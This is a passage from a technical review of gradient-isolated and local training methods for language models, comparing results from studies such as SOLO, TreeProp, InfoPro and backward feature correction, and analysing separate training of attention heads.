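In the four-block runs, Moon and colleagues also tracked the local loss of each block during training. The four curves nearly coincide. The first block gets almost as low a loss as the whole network, and each later block barely improves on the one before it, even though it starts from that block's output and has more layers to work with. The same happened at both sizes. Transformer predictors lowered all four curves but did not separate them.

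Moon and colleagues call this pattern representation myopia. Each block learns to predict the next token by itself and does little to prepare features for later blocks. The plateau that Grigore and colleagues found in a vision transformer looks similar. The curves alone do not show whether the first block destroyed information, kept it in a form that the next block could not easily use, or never extracted it from the text. A separate theory addresses what a block loses without corrections from later layers.

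Myopia also affects how we should interpret the gap. In the 125M model, the first block and its transformer predictor form a complete small language model of about four layers that trains end to end. If the other nine layers barely improve on it, an engineer might do nearly as well by training only a shallow model. The gap of 0.078 nats is therefore better compared with how much a 12-layer model normally gains over a four-layer one than with the loss of 2.771. Moon and colleagues did not train a shallower end-to-end model, so we can't tell how much of that gain the local network kept.

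### Predicting two tokens ahead

One way to make the first block less short-sighted is to have it predict further ahead. In the two-token design, its local loss is

ℒ₁ = ½ · CE(next token) + ½ · CE(token after next)

where CE is the cross-entropy. The second target is already in the training text, so it requires no extra communication between devices.

At 400M with four blocks, this lowered the gap from 0.075 to 0.062 nats, an improvement of about five times the estimated noise. At 125M the improvement was only 0.004. But when Moon and colleagues gave the same kind of loss to all three blocks that have a local predictor, the gap was larger than with next-token prediction alone, at 0.082 for 125M and 0.086 for 400M. In those runs the second token had a weight of 0.75 in the first block, 0.5 in the second and 0.25 in the third. Weighting the two tokens equally in every block, which they tried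 only at 125M, produced a gap of 0.085.

They attribute this to the two targets competing for a block's capacity. Predicting the token after next requires broader information about where the text is going, which makes the block less precise about the next token. This tradeoff is worthwhile early in the network, where many layers remain to turn the broader information into a sharp prediction, but close to the final readout few layers are left to recover the lost precision.

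The local losses are consistent with this account. In the 125M runs where every predictor predicted two tokens, the next-token loss was 3.087 at the first block, 2.929 at the second and 2.858 at the third, falling as the weight on the second token fell. Later blocks also have more layers below them, which could lower the loss by itself. But the curves hardly differed between blocks when all of them predicted only the next token, so the weights probably account for much of the difference. It is still a hypothesis that later layers make good use of the broader information.

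### How a contrastive loss went wrong

Moon and colleagues also tried the contrastive approach of Greedy InfoMax on the 125M model, split into two blocks. The lower block was trained to pick out its own future hidden vector from a set of decoys. When the decoys came from the same 4,096-token sequence, its loss fell as low as 0.09 nats, compared with ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats, for random guessing. But the next-token loss at the final readout stalled at around 7.3 nats, compared with about 2.9 when the lower block was trained to predict tokens.

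The block had learned a shortcut. Vectors in the residual stream carry information about their position in the sequence, so the block could identify the right vector by position alone, without using the content of the text.

Moon and colleagues then drew the decoys from the same position in other sequences, so position could no longer distinguish them. A block that relied only on position could not get the contrastive loss below about 2.8 nats. They also added next-token prediction to the local loss to keep the block tied to the text's content. The contrastive loss still fell to about 0.5, because the block learned to recognise which document a vector came from. It could pick out the right vector from position and document identity together, without predicting anything about the upcoming text.

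The next-token part of the loss prevented a collapse, but the gap was 0.154 nats with a single boundary. MLP predictors did less damage with three boundaries. A contrastive loss rewards persistent information, which is less useful here than in images and sound because document identity does little to determine the next word. A better choice of decoys might block both shortcuts, though there could be other shortcuts.

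### What the local predictors cost

Every local predictor needs its own readout to the whole vocabulary, which adds a lot of computation to a small model. At 125M parameters, a transformer predictor takes 0.24 billion operations per token, more than the 0.19 billion of the three-layer block it trains. At 400M, the predictor takes 0.35 billion and the block 0.64 billion. The predictor's share of the computation falls because the vocabulary stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. Two-token prediction takes more computation because it runs the readout twice.

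The following figures from Moon and colleagues are for the 400M model with four blocks. Memory is for the device with the largest share.

| Predictor | Gap at equal tokens | Extra training computation | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (end to end) | 0 | 0 | 29.2 GiB |
| MLP | +0.112 | 27% | 14.5 GiB |
| Transformer | +0.075 | 39% | 15.7 GiB |
| Transformer, two tokens at first block | +0.062 | 48% | 15.8 GiB |

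At 125M the extra computation is much greater: 57% with MLP predictors, 78% with transformer predictors and 97% with two-token prediction at the first block.

We can roughly estimate the gap at equal computation from the two end-to-end runs. The 400M run used about 8.3 times as much computation as the 125M run, and its loss was 0.353 nats lower. If loss falls steadily with the logarithm of computation, then 48% more computation would lower the end-to-end loss by

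0.353 × ln 1.48 / ln 8.3 ≈ 0.065 nats

That would double the gap of the best four-block design, from 0.062 to about 0.13. The same calculation for the plain transformer predictor also gives about 0.13, so the advantage of two-token prediction disappears. These estimates are rough because the calculation fits a line through only two points and lets the end-to-end model grow, so the two finished networks would differ in size. Returns to computation also usually diminish, which would make 0.065 an overestimate.

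Local training can take more computation without being slower, because devices do not have to wait for gradients. When Laskin and colleagues trained convolutional image classifiers on real hardware, training in local blocks processed 8–41% more images per second than pipelined backpropagation and halved the data sent between processors. But each predictor in their classifiers needed only 1,000 outputs, compared with 32,000 in the language models of Moon and colleagues. Moon and colleagues did not measure training speed, so we cannot tell from their results whether the saved waiting time makes up for the extra computation.

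The end-to-end memory figure of 29.2 GiB is for one device that holds the whole model, while the other figures are for a device that holds a quarter of it. Ordinary pipeline training also divides the layers between devices, so part of the saving comes from splitting the model, not from local training. Local training also lets a device discard a batch's activations as soon as it has updated its own block. Memory falls by about half rather than three quarters because every device also runs a predictor with its own large readout.

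### Shortening the path of the gradient

A less drastic alternative lets gradients travel between blocks, but by a much shorter route. *Breaking Chains with Trees* (Sushma, Nagarsekar and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called TreeProp, which estimates the vectors inside the network during training in an order that allows many layers to work at once.

Take a network with eight steps, where z₀ is the input, z₈ is the correct output and z₁ to z₇ are the vectors in between. TreeProp first estimates the middle vector, z₄, using an extra shortcut block that stands in for the first four steps. In the second round it estimates z₂ from z₀ and z₄, and at the same time z₆ from z₄ and z₈. The third round fills in z₁, z₃, z₅ and z₇ together. Each ordinary layer Fₙ now has an input and a target to aim for, and all layers can train in parallel. In the language models, the target for a layer below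 the top is

Fₙ(zₙ₋₁) + ½ · Jᵀ(zₙ₊₁ − Fₙ₊₁(Fₙ(zₙ₋₁)))

The expression in brackets is the next layer's error when it receives this layer's output. Jᵀ, the transpose of the next layer's matrix of derivatives, converts that error into a correction to the next layer's input. A layer therefore learns partly from the next layer's error, which gradient isolation rules out. The shortcut blocks can be removed after training.

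Sushma and colleagues tested TreeProp on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 18.19, compared with 16.03 for end-to-end training. With 36 layers and 774 million parameters, the figures were 17.87 and 15.83. The gaps are about 0.13 and 0.12 nats, larger than most that Moon and colleagues found with gradient-isolated blocks. But TreeProp separates every layer, while Moon and colleagues split the model in at most three places.

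The training data also differed. The models made 20 to 40 passes through WikiText-103, which has about 118 million tokens. The largest model therefore had about 0.15 distinct tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in Moon and colleagues' runs. Results from so much repetition may not hold for normal pretraining, where nearly all the text is new.

Sushma and colleagues compared the direction of TreeProp's updates with the true end-to-end gradient in a smaller model. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from about 0.42 to 0.59 during training, so the updates pointed broadly the right way but were still far from matching backpropagation's.

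The predicted speedups, about 5-fold for the 24-layer model and 6-fold for the 36-layer model, assume unlimited parallel hardware and instant communication. Sushma and colleagues timed the method on a recurrent network using a single GPU, and it ran 3.6 times as fast as backpropagation, compared with an ideal speedup of about 30-fold.

They also trained shallower end-to-end models, a comparison that is missing for gradient-isolated blocks. For this test, they added prediction losses at intermediate points so that the shortcut blocks could serve as smaller models. The full 12-layer TreeProp network reached a perplexity of 19.49, while end-to-end training reached 16.43 with 12 layers, 19.75 with seven and 20.00 with five. The 12-layer TreeProp network therefore did only about as well as an end-to-end network of half its depth, although the comparison is rough because learning rates differed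 between some runs. A route through five of TreeProp's blocks, three of them shortcuts, did better than the full network, with a perplexity of 17.76. This may be because small mismatches between separately targeted layers accumulate over the longer route.

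## What earlier layers lose when later layers cannot correct them

Gradient-isolated language models have so far finished training with a higher loss than end-to-end models, and Moon and colleagues found that the later blocks in such models barely improve on the first. There are two main explanations. *Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) argues that lower layers learn slightly wrong features, which improve only when higher layers train with them. *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2021) argues that lower layers discard information that higher layers need. A better local loss could keep a block from discarding information, but correcting its features seems to require some signal from the layers above.

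Yin and colleagues' method, SOLO, is a useful test of both explanations. Its blocks share one set of parameters but exchange no gradients, and its largest models reach a perplexity within a few percent of that of end-to-end training.

### Errors that only joint training repairs

Allen-Zhu and Li's argument has four steps:

1. The function that the network has to learn is the sum of a large simple part and a smaller complicated part, and the complicated part builds on the same features as the simple one.
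2. A lower layer that trains alone is fitted to the whole function. It cannot represent the complicated part, so training distorts its features slightly to pick up whatever they can of it.
3. Later layers build on the distorted features. If the lower layer no longer changes, the error stays and spreads upwards.
4. When all layers train together, the higher layers fit the complicated part. It then disappears from the error that the lower layer trains on, and the distortion shrinks.

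The fourth step is backward feature correction. A shortened version of one of their toy examples shows how it works. Suppose the target is

x₁⁴ + α(x₁⁴ + x₃)²

where α is small, say 0.1. The lower layer can square combinations of x₁² and x₃², so it could learn x₁⁴ exactly. But for some distributions of inputs, the best fit to the whole target is (x₁² + αx₃²)², which is wrong by about α. The upper layer uses this feature to build its own term, α((x₁² + αx₃²)² + x₃)². An error of size α, multiplied by α, leaves that term wrong by only about α². Once the upper layer accounts for most of the complicated part, what remains to mislead the lower layer has also shrunk from α to α². The lower layer's error falls from about 0.1 to 0.01, and further rounds reduce it again.

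Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this happens for a particular class of functions. Both the target and the network that learns it use squared activations, so ℓ layers can produce polynomials of degree 2^ℓ. The output is a weighted sum over layers, with weights αₗ that fall sharply with depth. The proof also requires layers that narrow quickly, well-conditioned weight matrices, at least one skip connection, and inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution or certain mixtures of Gaussians. Under these conditions, a variant of gradient descent learns the target to any accuracy, with time and data that grow polynomially with the input dimension d.

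The key result concerns the features themselves. If the first ℓ layers have trained together to an overall error of ε, the squared error of the features at a lower layer j is at most about

(αₗ₊₁² + ε²) / αⱼ²

With weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for three successive layers, training only the first leaves a squared error of up to about 0.01 in its features. Adding the second can reduce this to about 0.0001.

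Little of this carries over directly to transformers. The theorem doesn't cover attention, softmax or text. It applies only to depths that grow more slowly than log log d, which is about 3.3 when d is a trillion. It also shows that joint training succeeds, not that isolated training fails. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that kernel methods and two-layer networks need far more time or data, but they only argue that layer-wise training is unlikely to succeed. In the published version (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), they still claim only that no known algorithm, including layer-wise training, is efficient on these tasks.

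Their definition of layer-wise training is also narrow. Each layer trains with nothing above it and is frozen before the next one starts. In a footnote, they count methods with deep local predictors as hierarchical learning, because the predictor does some of the work of the higher layers. The argument therefore applies most strongly to layers with a linear predictor, and less clearly to blocks with a transformer predictor.

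Their experiments are better evidence about real networks. They trained the first eleven convolutional layers of a 34-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, then froze some of these layers and trained the rest of the network.

| Layers kept frozen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 69.9% |
| 1 to 9 | 71.5% |
| 1 to 7 | 74.8% |
| 1 to 5 | 77.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.4% |
| None | 79.4% |

The eleven layers alone reached 68.0%, so stacking the remaining layers on top added only two points while the eleven stayed frozen. Their weights after training alone had an average correlation of 0.96 with their weights after joint training, yet without this small adjustment the network scored almost ten points lower. The experiment does not show what the adjustment did. It might have removed errors from the features or restored information that the eleven layers had discarded.

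### Information that a greedy loss discards

Wang and colleagues divided a 32-layer residual network into modules and trained each module to classify CIFAR-10 images using its own linear classifier. Test error rose from 7.4% with end-to-end training to 10.3% with two modules and 24.6% with sixteen.

They then estimated how much information about the image and its label remained in the features at each depth. For the image, they trained a decoder to reconstruct it from the features. For the label, they trained a new convolutional network to predict it from the features. In the end-to-end network, information about the image fell gradually with depth, while information about the label stayed constant. In the greedily trained networks, both dropped within the first few modules.

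As in any chain of processing steps, later modules cannot recover information about the image that an earlier module has removed. An early module is too small to use all the information in the image that is relevant to the label, and its local loss does not train it to pass on the rest, so later modules that could use it never receive it. Early layers trained end to end are just as small, but they keep more information about the image, including much that turns out to be irrelevant.

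The weakest step is the claim that the information is gone. Both estimates depend on what a trained decoder can recover, so they can't distinguish lost information from information that is hard to decode. The distinction may matter little for later modules, which also have limited capacity to extract the information. It is also unclear how strongly the argument applies to transformers, where each layer adds to the residual stream, so information stays there unless a layer actively removes it. Skip connections alone do not prevent the problem, because the image classifier has them too. However, the classifier also reduces the resolution of its features as they pass through the network, which a transformer does not do.

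Their remedy, InfoPro, rewards a module for keeping information about its input, but ideally not the irrelevant part. Let I(a, b) be the mutual information between a and b, which measures how much one reveals about the other. For features h, input x and label y, the ideal loss is

α[−I(h, x) + β · I(h, r)]

Here α and β are weights, and r is the nuisance, meaning whatever in h is unrelated to the label, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. Nobody can measure r directly. But the label and the nuisance are independent, and h learns about both only through x, so

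I(h, r) ≤ I(h, x) − I(h, y)

Substituting this bound gives a loss without r:

−α(1 − β) · I(h, x) − αβ · I(h, y)

In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the first term with the error of a small decoder that reconstructs the image, and the second with a classification loss or a contrastive loss based on the labels. The first module did best with little weight on the label-based loss, while a later module needed more. The test errors below are for the 32-layer network and the contrastive version of InfoPro.

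| Method | 2 modules | 4 modules | 8 modules | 16 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier at each module | 10.3% | 16.1% | 21.2% | 24.6% |
| Decoupled greedy learning | 8.7% | 11.5% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| InfoPro | 7.8% | 8.6% | 11.1% | 12.8% |

InfoPro helps a lot, but only part of the gain comes from preserving information, because it also uses a larger local predictor than the linear classifier. With eight modules, the decoder and the larger predictor each lowered the error to between 14% and 16% when used alone, and to 11.1% when used together. With sixteen modules, the error was still more than five percentage points higher than with end-to-end training, so lost information is probably not the only cause of the gap.

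With a 110-layer network split into only two modules, InfoPro's error was 6.4%, compared with 6.5% for end-to-end training. On ImageNet, InfoPro matched or slightly beat end-to-end training in three large classifiers and used about 40% less memory.

All of these networks process images. Next-token prediction has far more possible outputs, and some of the mechanisms behind it span several layers. For example, an induction head, which continues repeated text, relies on a head in an earlier layer.

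### Path, readout and residual

Yin and colleagues looked for a part of the end-to-end gradient that a block could have without waiting. Take a network of K blocks whose final vector h_K goes through the readout W to give a score for every token, z = Wh_K. Applying the chain rule from the loss L back to the output of block k gives

∂L/∂hₖ = Mₖᵀ · Wᵀ · e, where Mₖ = ∂h_K/∂hₖ and e = ∂L/∂z

The three factors are the path back through the later blocks, the readout, and the error at the output, which Yin and colleagues call the residual. With cross-entropy, the residual is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6, that entry is −0.4 and the others add up to 0.4.

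A gradient-isolated block has a local predictor instead, made up of some extra layers φₖ and a readout Wₖ. Its gradient has the same form, but every factor is local:

Jₖᵀ · Wₖᵀ · eₖ, where Jₖ = ∂φₖ(hₖ)/∂hₖ

Mₖ and e depend on how the later blocks process the current batch, so a block that used them would have to wait for those later blocks to run. The readout W is a matrix of parameters that exists before the batch arrives, so any block can hold a copy.

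In SOLO, every local predictor uses a read-only copy of W from the previous training step, multiplied by a learned scale τₖ. Gradients pass through the copy into the predictor and its block without changing the copy, and only the final loss updates W. No block receives a gradient from any later loss, so the blocks remain gradient-isolated. The copy carries information from the later blocks to the earlier ones, but this information summarises only past batches.

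Adding and subtracting the mixed terms splits the difference between the local and the end-to-end gradient exactly into three parts:

Jₖᵀ(τₖWₖ − W)ᵀeₖ + JₖᵀWᵀ(eₖ − e) + (Jₖ − Mₖ)ᵀWᵀe

A shared readout removes the first part, except for the scale and the one-step delay. The second part remains because each block still trains on its own predictor's errors, and the third remains because two extra layers cannot behave exactly like the rest of the network. Yin and colleagues show that if the readout and path did match, the local gradient would point in broadly the right direction whenever the local predictions were close enough to the final ones.

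### Results from 340 million to 2 billion parameters

Yin and colleagues trained models with 24 layers on 15 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a general text collection. They divided each model into two or four blocks and put two extra transformer layers in every local predictor. For comparison, they trained some models with the usual design, in which each predictor has a private readout. The table gives perplexity per word on WikiText, averaged over three runs.

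| Model | End to end | SOLO, 2 blocks | Private readouts, 2 blocks | SOLO, 4 blocks | Private readouts, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | 28.04 | 29.05 | 29.47 | 31.19 | 31.79 |
| 1.3B | 21.61 | 22.29 | 22.73 | 23.59 | not listed |
| 2B | 20.93 | 21.57 | not listed | 22.21 | not listed |

With two blocks, SOLO's perplexity is 3.6% higher than that of end-to-end training at 340M and 3.1% higher at 2B. With four blocks, the gap falls from 11.2% to 6.1%. Sharing the readout only partly explains why these gaps are small. With two blocks, it removes 29% of the perplexity gap left by private readouts at 340M and 39% at 1.3B. With four blocks at 340M, it removes 16%.

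The larger models also had less training relative to their size. Fifteen billion tokens is about 44 per parameter at 340M but only 7.5 at 2B, well below the 20 that Moon and colleagues used. The gap might therefore have narrowed because the largest models were undertrained. The training curves at 340M and 1.3B are evidence against this, because the relative gap in validation perplexity formed within the first 2 billion tokens and then stayed almost flat. But these curves come from single runs and stop at 15 billion tokens, and there is no such curve for the 2B model.

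SOLO's gaps are also not clearly smaller than earlier ones. With four blocks, the 1.3B model's validation perplexity settled 6.5% to 7.2% above the end-to-end model's. If those figures are per token, as is usual, the gap is 0.063 to 0.070 nats, about the same as Moon and colleagues' best four-block result at 400M with private readouts. The data, model sizes and predictors all differ, so only the comparisons within each study are reliable.

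Without task-specific training, the models trained in blocks stayed within one point of the end-to-end model in average accuracy on six tasks. At 2B, the average was 46.1% for end-to-end training, 45.8% for two blocks and 45.3% for four. This average is not very sensitive, because scores on two of the tasks were close to guessing. They were between about 50% and 54% on WinoGrande, which has two possible answers, and 22% to 27% on the harder of two ARC science tests, which is mostly four-way multiple choice. LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, separates the models better. At 2B, accuracy on it fell from 39.9% with end-to-end training to 37.9% with two blocks and 37.1% with four.

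The gap in LAMBADA perplexity almost closes at 2B, but much of the apparent improvement comes from a worse end-to-end baseline, which scored 20.0 at 1.3B and 22.7 at 2B. SOLO with two blocks scored 23.0 at 2B.

All these comparisons use equal numbers of tokens, but SOLO's predictors add 11–13% to the training computation with two blocks and about 32% with four blocks at 2B.

### Why a common basis helps

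To find out why sharing a readout helps, Yin and colleagues trained 40M-parameter models, split into four blocks, on WikiText-103 for one epoch and varied only the readouts of the local predictors. They compared each block's local gradient with the true end-to-end gradient at the same point. The average cosine similarity was 0.32 with a separate random readout for each block, 0.52 with a separate learned readout for each block, and 0.70 with the shared readout.

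A shared readout gives every block the same basis, so a given direction in the residual stream raises the scores of the same tokens at every depth. To test whether this matters, one experiment used the final readout multiplied by a different fixed rotation for each block. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so each predictor had the same content to work with and could reach the same scores, but a given direction no longer corresponded to the same tokens in every block. Another experiment used one fixed random readout for all blocks. The end-to-end model's perplexity was 67.1.

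| Readout of the local predictors | No extra layers | Two extra layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the final readout (SOLO) | 76.2 | 70.1 |
| Private, learned | 81.7 | 75.4 |
| Copy of the final readout, rotated differently for each block | 89.4 | 77.4 |
| Random, the same for all blocks | 104.4 | 94.6 |
| Random, different for each block | 116.4 | 98.8 |

When the predictors had no extra layers, the rotations raised perplexity by 13.3, even though the readout still contained everything the final block had learned. Sharing one random readout, despite its containing nothing useful, lowered perplexity by 12.0 compared with using separate random ones. Both effects shrink when the predictors have extra layers, which can learn part of the translation between bases. Each variant had one main run, but paired runs differed by only about 0.4.

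The gradients fit this explanation. Each block adds its update to the stream it receives, so the blocks below determine its basis. The first block is trained with the token embedding, so its basis is not fixed in advance. The cosine similarity for its parameter gradients was 0.80 with or without rotation. With rotation, the similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.67 for the second block and from 0.84 to 0.61 for the third.

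Private learned readouts did far better than a shared random one, so a common basis is not enough by itself. The content of the readout also has to suit blocks that train locally. Yin and colleagues trained new models from the start using a frozen readout from a finished model. Readouts from SOLO models gave lower perplexity than readouts from end-to-end models, by 1.0 to 2.0 at most sizes and by slightly more at 40M. The frozen SOLO readout and the live copy produced about the same similarity to the true gradient but different perplexities, so that similarity does not fully explain perplexity.

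In image classification, shared readouts had no consistent advantage over private ones, and a random readout did almost no harm when there were fewer classes than feature dimensions. In language modeling, however, a random readout raised perplexity by as much as 33% over a private one. The basis seems to matter when the vocabulary is much larger than the stream's width, so InfoPro's image experiments could not have revealed this problem.

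### Readable inner layers

SOLO's local predictors can be kept after training, so each block makes its own next-token prediction. In the 1.3B model with four blocks, WikiText perplexity was 28.2 after the first block, 24.8 after the second, 24.2 after the third and 23.6 at the end. The first block and its predictor, eight layers in all, did about as well as the complete 340M end-to-end model. The last twelve layers lowered perplexity by only 5%. Later blocks add more than in Moon and colleagues' runs, but most of the improvement still comes early.

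Yin and colleagues compared these predictions with those from the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout directly to its inner layers. On 27 prompts, SOLO's inner predictions matched the end-to-end model's final top prediction 71–75% of the time. Logit-lens predictions from the end-to-end model's own inner layers matched it 16–51% of the time.

The comparison favours SOLO because its blocks have two trained predictor layers to translate their output, while the end-to-end model has none. A trained probe on the end-to-end model would have been a fairer test. In the 40M models, Yin and colleagues removed this advantage by applying the final readout directly to each block's output. SOLO's top predictions agreed with those of an end-to-end model, read in the same way at the same depth, about 60–75% of the time from the first block on. With private readouts, agreement stayed around 10–25%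 until the final block. Sharing a readout therefore changes the residual stream, at least in small models. It makes the stream easier to read as a guess about the next token, but doesn't show what each layer computes.

### Mixed results on speed

SOLO was faster than pipeline backpropagation mainly in a model built for the speed test, with 96 narrow layers, a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens and only one extra layer in each local predictor. On eight devices, it was 18% faster than an ordinary pipeline when each batch was split into 24 pieces and about as fast with 72. With 256 pieces it was 6% slower, because the pipeline then had little idle time, while SOLO's predictors still took time to run. SOLO's low memory use also allows larger pieces. With the best piece size for each method, SOLO was 1.44 times as fast as the pipeline.

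With the same piece size, however, SOLO was slower on the 24-layer architecture used for pretraining, running at 0.72 to 0.91 times the speed of the ordinary pipeline. Each device held only 3 to 12 layers, so the two extra layers were a large addition.

Ordinary data-parallel training, in which every device holds a full copy of the model, is sometimes a better baseline than a pipeline. On the eight-device machine, it was faster than both pipelines at the same piece size, but it needed 40 GB per device, while SOLO needed 5 GB. In the 2B pretraining runs, SOLO was 15–26% slower than end-to-end training and used 11–44% less memory. SOLO is therefore most useful when memory or the connections between devices are the bottleneck.

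### Coordination through shared parameters

SOLO weakens the assumption that lower blocks need gradients from above to coordinate with the rest of the network. Part of that coordination is a common basis, which changes slowly enough to be shared by copying a parameter matrix. Ordinary training may also establish coordination from the output downwards. *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* (2026) tracks six language models from four families, all trained end to end, and finds that neighbouring layers align the main directions of their feed-forward transformations early in training, starting near the output and progressing towards the input.

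The two findings are consistent, because SOLO is designed to give the lower blocks a reference from the output. But the alignment study examines feed-forward weights, not the readout's basis, and does not show that training would fail without the alignment. Models with GELU feed-forward sublayers keep the alignment, while those with the newer SwiGLU design gradually lose it, so a finished network does not seem to depend on it.

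In Allen-Zhu and Li's account of backward feature correction, higher layers correct lower ones through the output error e. Once the higher layers have fitted the complicated part of the target, that part no longer contributes to e and stops distorting the layers below. SOLO shares the readout but gives each block its own error eₖ, so a lower block keeps training on everything its own predictor gets wrong, even where later blocks already get it right. Deeper predictors help, as the theory would suggest, but they do not close the gap with end-to-end training. In a 256M model with four blocks, perplexity was 8.6% higher than with end-to-end training when the predictors had no extra layers, 2.7% higher when they had three and 2.5% higher when they had eight.

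The argument about lost information also still holds, though the loss seems to do less harm in practice when a language model has only two or four blocks. Each SOLO block is still trained to predict the next token immediately, and its objective doesn't reward keeping any other information. A layer can be easy to read and make good predictions yet still lose details that a later layer could have used.

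SOLO's blocks are not fully independent either, because they train on live activations from below and need regular copies of the readout from above. In tests with four blocks, refreshing the copy every 50 steps changed perplexity by less than half a percent, but refreshing it every 100 steps raised perplexity by 1.9%, and every 200 steps by 3.0%.

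## Training attention heads separately

Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, unlike stacked blocks, but training them separately is still difficult because the layers above receive only the sum of their outputs. The best output for one head therefore depends on the outputs of the others. A head trained alone learns to supply as much of the sum as it can by itself.

### Two heads and one sum

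Suppose a layer has to output a + b, where a and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Head A receives only a and multiplies it by a weight w. Head B receives only b and multiplies it by a weight v. The layer outputs the sum, wa + vb, so the correct weights are w = v = 1.

If head A trains alone to predict a + b with the smallest squared error, it learns

w = cov(a + b, a) / var(a) = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

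The extra 0.5 in head A's weight accounts for b, which is not an input to head A but can be partly predicted from a. Head B also learns a weight of 1.5, for the same reason. Each weight is the best one for a head used alone, but together the heads output 1.5(a + b), which is 1.5 times the target. The target has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, and the error has a variance of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so 25% of the variance remains unexplained. Head A alone also leaves 25% unexplained, so adding head B does not reduce the error.

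When the correlation is ρ, each head learns a weight of 1 + ρ. Together, the two heads leave a fraction ρ² unexplained, while one head alone leaves (1 − ρ)/2. At a correlation of 0.9, the pair leaves 81% unexplained and a single head leaves 5%. At zero correlation, each head learns a weight of 1 and independent training is exact.

More heads make the problem worse. If eight heads each receive a different number, and every pair of numbers has a correlation of 0.5, each head learns a weight of 4.5 when it trains alone. The layer's output is then 4.5 times the correct value, which is a bigger error than outputting zero.

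The heads can avoid this by taking turns, with each one fitting whatever the other leaves unexplained:

| Step | w | v | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads train alone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Head B refits to what head A leaves | 1.5 | 0.75 | 6.25% |
| Head A refits to what head B leaves | 1.125 | 0.75 | 1.56% |
| Head B refits again | 1.125 | 0.9375 | 0.39% |

Each refit cuts the unexplained variance to a quarter, so the error converges to zero. This procedure is a form of block coordinate descent, which updates one group of parameters while the others stay fixed.

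To refit, head A needs only vb, the number that head B currently outputs, and no gradient from head B. This output is easier to supply than a gradient from the layers above, but the heads then no longer train separately, because every update requires the current outputs of the other heads.

In this example, multiplying the assembled output by 2/3 would also correct the error exactly, but only because the two heads overlap symmetrically. Real heads overlap to different degrees, and each also has to learn which positions to attend to.

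### How joint training divides the work

The example has a single best solution because each head receives a different input, but real heads all read from the same residual stream. If both heads could read a and b, head A could supply all, half or none of the sum, as long as head B supplied the rest.

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves this for a small attention model with three heads and three features. If cₕⱼ measures how strongly head h passes on feature j, the loss depends only on the totals

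wⱼ = c₁ⱼ + c₂ⱼ + c₃ⱼ

Only one set of totals across the heads minimises the loss, but those totals can be divided among the heads in more than one way. The work also shows that gradient descent from a small random start concentrates each feature in a single head. Other divisions give the same loss, so this one comes from how the heads learn together. Heads trained separately would have no such pressure to differ, and several might learn the same useful feature. Even after joint training, one head can carry several features, so deleting it to remove an unwanted feature may remove a useful one too.

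Heads in small language models similarly take on distinct roles during joint training, but heads can also end up duplicating one another. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers without feed-forward sublayers on strings of 0s, 1s and 2s, where the 2s were noise. The model had to output one token if the string contained more 1s than 0s and another if it did not, followed by an end marker.

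Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier to the output of each head in a model with 16 heads. About half of the classifiers were more than 98% accurate, and about 40% did little better than chance. The successful heads had all learned to attend about equally to 0s and 1s and to ignore the 2s. Zsámboki and colleagues call this a pseudo-ensemble, since each of these heads solves the whole counting task by itself.

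However, with all other heads zeroed, nearly every head gave an accuracy of 50% through the model's own output layer. A new classifier came close to perfect accuracy with groups of three or four heads, while the output layer needed most of the 16. Individual heads were strongly biased towards one answer or the other, and these biases balanced out only across many heads. The study attributes the biases to the need to output the end marker at the right moment. The model therefore depended on combining most of its heads, even though what they computed was redundant.

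Zsámboki and colleagues also compared heads trained alone with heads trained together, using one-dimensional heads and token embeddings of width 2.

| | Heads trained | Above 98% accuracy | Perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 networks with one head | 300 | 9.7% | 1.7% |
| 100 networks with 64 heads | 6,400 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Their conclusion that heads perform much better after separate training is true per head, but not per network. With 64 heads, a success rate of 2.0% means an average of 1.3 successful heads in each network, while a network with one head has about a one in ten chance of containing a successful head. The rate per head may be lower with 64 heads because, as in the additive example, once some heads have reduced the error, less of it remains to improve the others.

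Each lone head learned from the final loss of its own one-layer network, so the comparison also does not test a local objective.

### Early experiments with individual heads

The main experiments on training or designing individual attention heads in working language systems date from 2018 to 2020. They used small models, mostly for translation, and all of them still trained most of the parameters on the network's final loss.

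Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads*, came closest to taking turns. In a layer with eight heads, they treated each set of seven as an "expert" and added a small gating network that weights the eight possible experts according to the input. Training alternates between two kinds of update:

1. In a gate update, the layer combines all the experts, and only the gating network changes.
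2. In an expert update, the gating network picks one expert for each training example. The layer runs with those seven heads alone, and they change while the gating network stays fixed.

On English–German translation, this model scored 28.4 BLEU, compared with 27.6 for an ordinary transformer of nearly the same size. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On WikiText-103, its perplexity was 18.71, compared with 19.03 for the ordinary model. These gains depended on alternating the updates. When Peng and colleagues updated the gates and all the heads together, the results were slightly worse than the ordinary model's on both tasks, at 27.5 BLEU and a perplexity of 19.12. The gains also depended on the learned gates, since picking experts at random gave 27.7 BLEU and a perplexity of 19.26.

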